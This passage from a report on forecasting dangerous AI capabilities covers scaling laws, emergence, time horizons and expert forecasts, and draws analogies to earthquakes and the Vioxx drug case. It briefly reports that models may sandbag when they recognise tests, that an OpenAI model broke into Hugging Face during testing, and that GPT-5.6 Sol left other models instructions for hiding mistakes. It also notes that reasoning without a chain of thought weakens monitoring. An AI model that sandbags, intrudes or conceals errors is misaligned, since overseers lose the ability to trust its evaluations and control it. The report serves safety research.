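where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude *M* or more. The constant *b* is usually close to 1, so each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. For the whole world *a* is roughly 8, which gives about 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 6 or above, 10 of magnitude 7 or above, and one of magnitude 8 or above.

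Engineers can use such a record without predicting individual earthquakes. In 2014 the US Geological Survey and its partners combined it with measurements of local faults and estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or above in the San Francisco area over thirty years. A city can base its building codes on that estimate. But extrapolating to the largest events is risky. The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's north-east coast in 2011 was stronger than any forecast in the country's official hazard assessments.

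The earthquake law holds because the plates that cause earthquakes move at about the same speed from one century to the next. AI has no similar stability, and current models differ so much in ability from those used in 2023 that a count of past incidents is a poor guide to the next year. Suppose regulators recorded 100 minor AI incidents, 10 serious ones and no disasters in a year. Applying the earthquake law would give an estimate of one disaster a year, but regulators would have no good reason to apply it, and a single new model could change all three numbers.

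A model's capabilities also depend on its developer's decisions. A company can remove detailed virology from the training data, or train a model intensively on hacking exercises. Its staff know what they are about to train, which gives them a source of foresight that seismologists lack. Outsiders don't know this, and competition may change a company's plans at short notice. After release, users add tools and fine-tune the models they can access. An evaluation therefore describes one version of a model in one setting, whereas a survey of a geological fault remains useful for decades.

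Finally, a model may react to being tested. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but it can't recognise a sampling team and behave differently while the team is there. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform ("sandbag"), and repeating the test would then give the same misleading result.

### Medicines as a middle case

Medicines share features with both AI and natural hazards. A company designs a drug, tests it on increasing numbers of people and can keep it off the market, but nobody fully understands how it will affect millions of different people. Regulators therefore require trials before sale and surveillance afterwards.

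The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a well-documented example. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 1999 after trials with around 5,000 patients, and tens of millions of people later took it. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might have protected the patients taking it. The regulator added information about the heart risk to Vioxx's label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

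Merck was meanwhile running a trial to see whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events for every 100 people treated for a year, compared with 0.78 among those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. Researchers at the regulator and elsewhere later estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

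A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen one or two of these events in a year, and probably one if none had taken it, so no single doctor could have noticed the difference. Doctors' reports work well when a drug causes something rare and strange, but they are bad at revealing a rise in something common. Settling the question took a trial with a comparison group.

The same weakness would affect surveillance of AI. If a model helped someone carry out a completely new kind of attack, investigators would probably notice. If it made ordinary fraud 50% more common, each case would look like any other fraud, and banks might blame the economy. To detect the increase, investigators would need incident reports and an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without the model. A developer could release a model in some countries first and compare fraud there with fraud elsewhere, though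 criminals in one country can easily defraud people in another, which would make the model's effect harder to measure.

After Vioxx, the United States kept requiring trials before sale and strengthened its monitoring of drugs already on the market. In 2007 Congress gave the regulator stronger powers to require studies after approval, and the agency later built Sentinel, a system that searches insurance and health records for side effects. AI developers could copy this combination quite closely, but they would have to allow for how quickly their products change. Vioxx remained the same drug from 1999 to 2004, so five years of evidence accumulated about a single product. Developers replace or update their models within months. By the time a slow-moving harm became visible, most users might have moved to another model, and investigators would have to work out whether the finding still applied.

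### When a warning comes too late

Surveillance prevents harm only if someone can detect a problem and respond before most of the damage is done. Detecting the problem with Vioxx and withdrawing the drug took five years, but the withdrawal still protected everyone who would have taken it later. Software can leave much less time to respond. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds and reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A two-day reporting deadline or a ten-day investigation would have been too slow to help.

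Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, and machines whose owners had installed it were safe. The response to harm this fast has to be in place before the alarm. Surveillance can still help by picking up earlier and slower signs, such as a model that finds similar flaws in a test or a criminal who tries and fails to build a worm. But somebody has to decide in advance which signs matter and list them.

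Some harms can't be undone even if they are slow. If a model teaches someone how to make a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close the account, but the person keeps the knowledge. The developer could still warn the authorities and fix the model for everyone else, which would help a lot if the first user hasn't yet acted. For this kind of hazard, though, developers have to rely mainly on tests before release. Early cases of spam or small-scale fraud are harmful but survivable, so developers can reasonably rely more on surveillance for those.

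When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its ability to see how people use the model. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't use tools like Clio to monitor conversations, and no company can ban them or switch the model off. Surveillance then has to focus on real-world effects, much as Adalja's clinics watch for pneumonia instead of particular viruses. Banks, hospitals and network operators might notice new kinds of attack, but they would often not know which model was responsible, or whether a model was involved at all. A company that plans to publish weights therefore has a stronger reason to test thoroughly first.

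Harm can also happen before release, as it did when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. Monitoring only customers would have missed this. Developers also need to monitor models during training, testing and internal use, and outsiders have few ways to check that they do. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state, by default every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company can summarise only what it has noticed. If models leave one another instructions on hiding mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during training, a log the models can't edit, like the one suggested for the coding agent, would probably improve safety more than a shorter reporting deadline.

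## Whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers who test against a list depend on models improving gradually. In the invented cyber evaluation earlier, the alarm could go off in time only because models solved a few more tasks each month. If every model scored zero for three years and the next one reached the dangerous level, developers would have no good place to set the alarm, and a series of precursor tests would probably turn from fail to pass all at once. Advocates of open-ended search and surveillance worry about this case. If capabilities grow smoothly, anyone who keeps measuring gets a warning. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, and researchers have been running experiments on the question since 2022.

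### What grows smoothly

A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure used in OpenAI's November proposal.

Loss falls very regularly as developers spend more computing power on training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual form of this "scaling law", a power law:

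*L*(*C*) = α*C*^(−β).

*C* is the computing power used in training, and researchers estimate the constants α and β from smaller training runs. *L* is the reducible loss, meaning the loss above a minimum that training can't remove because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. If β were 0.05, a value invented for illustration, ten times the computing power would multiply the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each tenfold increase would give the same 11% cut, whatever the size of the model.

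A more detailed version separates the number of weights, *N*, from the amount of training data, *D*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^*m* + *b*/*D*^*n*.

Here *L* is the total loss and *e* is its floor. A developer who adds weights but no data shrinks only the middle term, so progress slows.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the regularity of loss with performance on particular tasks. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares loss to a seasonal average and performance on a single task to the weather on one day, which is much harder to predict.

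A model's average loss can be predictable even when its specific abilities are not, because each task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was awkward for safety, because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models while the abilities those models will gain remain uncertain.

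### Emergence, and the reply that it comes from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent. An ability is emergent in this sense if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, was still at chance with 5 × 10²³. GPT-3's developers thought that its design or training objective might be the problem and suggested training a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had much the same design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored well above chance, so the people who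 knew GPT-3 best had misjudged what would improve the score.

The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 started to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues therefore didn't claim that any ability requires a particular scale, and they expected better training data to give smaller models some abilities.

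In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. Exact match, a typical discontinuous metric, gives a point only if the whole answer is right.

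Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is *q*²⁰. If *q* rises from 0.90 to 0.99, that chance rises from about 12% to 82%, although accuracy per token has improved by only nine percentage points.

Now suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the chance of a wrong token:

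| Computing power (smallest model = 1) | Chance of getting a token wrong | Chance of getting all 20 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

On a 100-question test, a tester who counted only perfect answers would probably see 0 from the smallest model and about 1 from the next, and would have little reason to expect 12, 36 and 60 from the three larger models. A tester who counted wrong tokens would see the error rate halve between the first two models and could predict the rest of the table. Asking far more questions would also help, but the smallest model would need about 27,000 attempts for each perfect answer.

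Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that loss on the correct answer was already falling while the score stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model picks one of a few options instead of having to get a long answer exactly right.

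### When every step has to be right

The calculation above largely answers whether models change abruptly inside, but it helps less with worries about harm. Suppose an intruder has to get through 20 steps, and one failed step alerts the defenders. The intruder's chance of success is then also *q*²⁰. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in eight to about four in five. Defenders care about this overall chance, which jumps, and the smoother rise in per-step reliability is useful to them only as a warning.

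Testers get that warning only if they know which smooth metric to track. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that researchers may find the smooth metric only after seeing a jump on the natural one, and that some tasks, such as writing code that works, have no obvious substitute metric. This is a serious objection to taking reassurance from Schaeffer's result. The objection is weaker when a developer has already listed a hazard and split it into steps, because testers can measure each step separately, as Apollo suggests doing with precursors. Testers still have to combine the steps' success rates correctly, and real steps are rarely independent. For example, a model that misunderstands the network at step 3 may fail the next ten steps for the same reason.

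The same arithmetic can produce a jump without a larger model. Suppose a failed step doesn't alert anyone, the model can tell when it has failed, and a user writes software that lets it retry each failed step once. If the tries are independent, the failure rate per step falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. A developer who studied only how scores change with computing power would miss this jump, because the model's weights haven't changed.

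### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Some jumps survive a change of metric. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on exams like this researchers can look at the probability a model gives to each option instead of only marking its choice right or wrong. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers did so with checkpoints saved during training. One of their metrics was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores

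0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and a perfect one scores 0. On MMLU and on a second exam, C-Eval, accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer all stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then all three improved. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw jumps under a continuous metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

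Chance can also play a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and varied the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They scored each model by its loss on the worst token of the answer. Although this metric is continuous, the results fell into separate clusters, with some models much better than others trained the same way. If large models behave like this, a developer can use experiments on small ones to estimate the odds that its next model will have an ability, but not to determine whether it will. The developer will probably do only one full-sized run, so it can't average results across seeds.

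The dispute is not fully settled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, and says that Schaeffer and his co-authors had accepted that some discontinuities could be genuine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. For a developer with a release date, though, it matters more whether anyone can predict a jump.

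### Seeing a jump from below it

Snell and colleagues tried to predict jumps using only models that hadn't made them yet. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the jump occur in weaker models, and that more examples move it further. Their method uses this pattern:

1. Take many checkpoints of a small model, nearly all of which are still doing no better than chance on the task.
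2. Fine-tune them on different numbers of examples. For each number, find the loss *E* at which scores start to rise. The score stays at a floor *B* until the model's loss *L* falls below *E*, and then climbs in a straight line: score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.
3. Fit a curve to how *E* depends on the number of examples *D*: *E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *c*.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which the jump should occur without fine-tuning.

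They fitted the curve on a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the method could have predicted each jump. On MMLU, it predicted the jump from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

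This was the first convincing sign that a flat line of failures contains usable information, but a fourfold lead is short. PaLM took about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3, so a method with this reach, starting from GPT-3, would not have predicted PaLM's result on Word in Context. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted results a thousandfold ahead, though only on tasks where models had already started to improve. They also expected a jump at around 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, on APPS, a hard programming test that every version of Meta's LLaMA 2 failed almost completely. They couldn't check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion weights.

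To apply the method to a dangerous ability, the team would need worked examples of the task, often at least a few hundred, and would have to train models to perform the very task it fears. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as it would to break into a network.

### How often there is a trend to follow

Once models start to improve on a task, forecasters may try to extrapolate the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this would have worked. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28 (61%), scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. All 28 are hard to forecast, but only some of them involve a sudden jump.

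The trend also depended on details that seem minor. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the results for three of them differed between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Testers who find a smooth curve for a cyber evaluation can't assume that it will still hold if the questions are rewritten.

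Some of the irregularity comes from noisy tests. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used small models to predict a 13-billion-weight model's scores on 30 tasks. The predictions tended to be worse on tasks where the large model's score fluctuated between checkpoints near the end of training. Differences in this noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error between tasks. Developers can easily reduce the noise by averaging several checkpoints or dropping unreliable questions, so the 39% is probably not a permanent limit. Lourie, Hu and Cho also acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem.

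Hu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 39% study, have since made some progress. They trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how accuracy had changed while other models were training, rather than assuming a particular shape of curve. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network forecasts the rest. Across 66 tasks its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, the S-shaped curves that researchers usually fit. The network did better even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true later loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The network can also estimate its own uncertainty, and the ranges it gave to cover 80% of results covered about 78%.

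Scores on many of these tasks hardly changed, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from past runs would have been off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. Hu and colleagues also tested only classification tasks, where a model chooses among given answers, and they warn that tasks requiring a model to write something may scale differently. Most of the capabilities on hazard lists involve writing something.

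Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a way to measure a model's progress on a task it can't yet do. They give it an expert's written solution and check how highly it ranks each of the expert's tokens as the next one. A model that can't finish a proof may still rank most of the steps highly. On ten multiple-choice tests, they used early checkpoints of one model to forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss. They forecast much further ahead than Snell and colleagues did, but on easier material, since they were predicting ordinary test scores that weren't flat at the start. They haven't yet shown that such forecasts work for hard reasoning problems or for agents.

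### How small the experiments can be

A developer would get the earliest warning from the smallest models, but many researchers had concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million weights were useless for finding scaling laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute that conclusion to poor tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before each training run, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. They used models of 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

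Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Searching for good settings in small models still takes relatively little compute, since one training run at a billion weights uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Some apparent surprises at larger scales may therefore have come from poorly tuned small models.

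These forecasts also have a limited range. When the researchers repeated the fit with fresh samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because small errors in the estimated floor mattered more there. The study also predicts only loss, so a developer still has to find out what a model with a given loss can do in practice. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they reach the same loss. If this holds, a developer who changes only a model's size or design can use an older model with equal loss as a guide to the new one's capabilities. But developers constantly change their training data, and the older model is then no longer a reliable guide.

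### Tasks that nobody has written down

Each of these methods for predicting scores requires an existing task. Snell and colleagues need examples to fine-tune on, Hu and colleagues need early scores on the task, and Patel and colleagues need experts who can already solve it. Developers can forecast loss without any task, but they can't tell from the forecast which abilities a model will have. BIG-Bench is a public collection of more than 200 tasks, and Wei and colleagues suggested looking for future jumps among the dozens on which even the largest models still scored no better than chance. That is sensible advice for a developer with a hazard list, who could turn each entry into a test, record how badly current models fail it, and revise the date when they expect models to pass as the results change.

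Some users found that GPT-4's base model could identify them from their drafts. Nobody had a test for this ability, so there was no trend to extrapolate, however smoothly the ability had grown. Ganguli and colleagues expected such cases to be common, because a model accepts any input and some of its abilities stay unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals them. A team could have written a test and started forecasting the next model's performance only after users had discovered the ability.

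## How far ahead dangerous capabilities can be forecast

A test for a listed hazard measures how a developer's models perform today. Because some safeguards take a year or more to build, the developer also needs to know roughly when a model will pass the test to have them ready in time. Forecasters have mainly tried predicting results on hard tests from results on easier ones, extending trends over time, and asking experts. Models have often reached test scores earlier than forecasters expected. The practical help that models give people is harder to predict, and in at least one trial it fell short of what experts had expected.

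### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

To fit the scaling laws in the previous section, researchers have to train a series of models, which few people outside the large companies can afford. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that already existed. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ruan and his co-authors used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including general knowledge, school maths and programming. A family is a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes.
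2. Reduce each model's eight scores to three numbers, using a technique (principal component analysis) that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most.
3. Check that within each family these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the three numbers, *S*, to the score on a harder test: score = 1/(1 + e^(−(β·*S* + α))).

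The first of the three numbers accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and all three together accounted for about 97%. The first number works like a measure of general ability, since a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Two of the tasks were unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both standard examples of abilities that appear suddenly. With this many models, scores on both tasks followed a smooth but steep curve, and the researchers could predict where it would rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. On two collections of agent tasks, the method predicted GPT-4's score from models that scored more than ten percentage points lower. In May 2024, the researchers also published predictions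 for models that didn't exist yet, which proved accurate for 20 models released by September.

This kind of forecasting takes few resources, because 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for many purposes. But it works only if someone has already run the hard test on those models and some of them have begun to pass it.

A developer planning a training run may want to know the best benchmark score its compute could produce. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this for six benchmarks, using results from about 7,000 models. For each benchmark, they drew a curve showing the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of training compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve reaches 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult maths problems. On four benchmarks, a curve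 from one period still fitted the next period's models to within two percentage points. On maths, the curve kept moving up from one period to the next, probably because developers were finding better ways to train models for it.

The check was fairly easy to pass. Most of the periods lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that the earlier ones had covered. A curve also passes if 4% of new models score above it instead of the intended 2%, and the models above the curve matter most to someone worried about hazards. Zhang and colleagues add that a really new training method could raise the whole curve.

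*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts AI agents' test scores at future dates. It uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people choose the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so the researchers extended that line to a future date and used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a test score. When they tried this on past data, withholding the later results, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the score directly from the date.

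In February 2025 they forecast three results for January 2026:

| Test | Simple agent | Agent with the best available tools and prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two columns differ so much on SWE-bench because scores depend heavily on the effort put into the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62% with the best public agent.

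The software forecast was slightly high. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time. The cyber forecast was much too low. Pimpale and his co-authors expected a well-equipped agent to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% range that began that April. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the challenges, with thirty attempts at each. Allowing thirty attempts inflates the score, but the model was probably still well ahead of the forecast.

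Both forecasts came from the same rating, so a better estimate of general ability would not have corrected both errors. A rating based on which chat responses people prefer also can't show which skills developers will soon train hardest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They could also test their method only over short periods, some of them two months long, so they had little evidence of its accuracy a year ahead.

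### Extending a trend in time

Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, avoids this problem by rating tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

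*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR also times people who are new to the code, so someone who knew the project might finish its two-hour tasks much faster.

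Horizons have grown exponentially, which means that they double in a roughly constant time. If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it will be

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon today. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. If it doubles every 8 months, it will reach about 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two.

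The same difference changes when a model is forecast to reach a dangerous threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at 8 hours, a developer has 12 months to prepare on the faster trend and 24 on the slower one. Safeguards that take 18 months to develop would be six months late on the faster trend and six months early on the slower one.

The right doubling time to use is unclear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The recent figures also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were largely the same. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 10 hours if it doubled every 109 days and about 17 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

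The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is just over two doublings above the bottom, or about six months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

METR was also running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success drops off. In June METR got conflicting estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and it does not appear to have published one for GPT-6 Astra by early December. Anyone extending the trend into 2027 therefore has to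 start from figures that are already several months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has tracked the same kind of trend for hacking. It measures an 80% horizon on tasks such as taking a program apart to find its weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and had shortened it to 4.7 months by February 2026. The new estimate looked solid, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend.

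Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Horizons would take 16 months to grow from there to 64 minutes at the November rate, and a little over 9 months at the February rate. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Leaving out one model at a time only tests whether a single past result is distorting the trend, so it can't show whether the next model will follow that trend. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks couldn't settle the question because the models were passing nearly all of them. AISI had capped how much text a model could process on each task because success rates were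 otherwise too high to calculate a horizon.

Release dates are also an imperfect guide to when capabilities will improve. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. A forecaster waiting for the next model release would have missed this improvement.

Another forecast went out of date even faster. Researchers had measured how hard a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning (a "chain of thought"), expressed as a time horizon. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning have less to read when it doesn't need to write any. From data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, a model from September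 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra passes almost everything in the test, but even its low end is above the forecast for 2028.

Trend lines are still useful. Someone who extended METR's line in early 2025 would have correctly expected much more capable agents within a year. But the line should not be used to predict a single date. A developer could set its deadlines for safeguards using the fastest doubling time of recent years and recalculate after every new model. It would finish some safeguards before it needed them, which is expensive, but much less so than finishing them after a dangerous model exists.

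### Asking experts

Experts can use knowledge that charts don't contain, such as what laboratories are working on or how hard it is to grow a virus. Researchers usually define an event precisely, ask each expert separately for a probability or a date, and report the median. They often ask for a second probability, assuming that something else has happened first.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used this method for biological weapons in 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes how it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the institute's summary memo of the same name, the main question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models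 had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

The experts expected this last milestone to be years away, but a model had already met it, in 2025. The milestone was based on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people and models can work out what has gone wrong in a complicated experiment. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

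The experts' own answers show that the mistake about the date had a large effect on their estimate of risk. If one person had held both median views, she could not have thought it more than 20% likely that models would have those abilities by 2028, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. On learning that a model had them, she should have raised her estimate of the risk about fivefold. Medians come from different people, so the real experts' views need not fit together this neatly. In the terms of this report's first section, the ability was on the list but mistimed.

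The institute also asks a panel questions about AI several times a year. In the 2026 round described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked about METR's chart. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, which Mythos Preview nearly reached on 8 May. This question was much easier than the one about virology, since the panel could look at several years of METR's results.

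Examples like these may overstate how often experts predict that capabilities will arrive later than they do. People notice immediately when a milestone arrives earlier than forecast, but they can't confirm that a forecast for 2030 was too early until 2030. A fair assessment would include every forecast whose date has passed, and there are still few of those for dangerous capabilities.

In one case where the results are now known, most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting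 competitions) to predict the results. The forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices without models. The median forecast was that 12% of that group would complete three core tasks, but only 7% did. So part of the error probably came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners, not from misjudging AI.

A company that replaced its panel of experts with a current AI model would have little reason to expect earlier warnings. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked which of four techniques would lead to an advance correctly 79% of the time. But it was right about whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates were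 9.5 months late on average, partly because the dated questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026.

### From a test score to a harm

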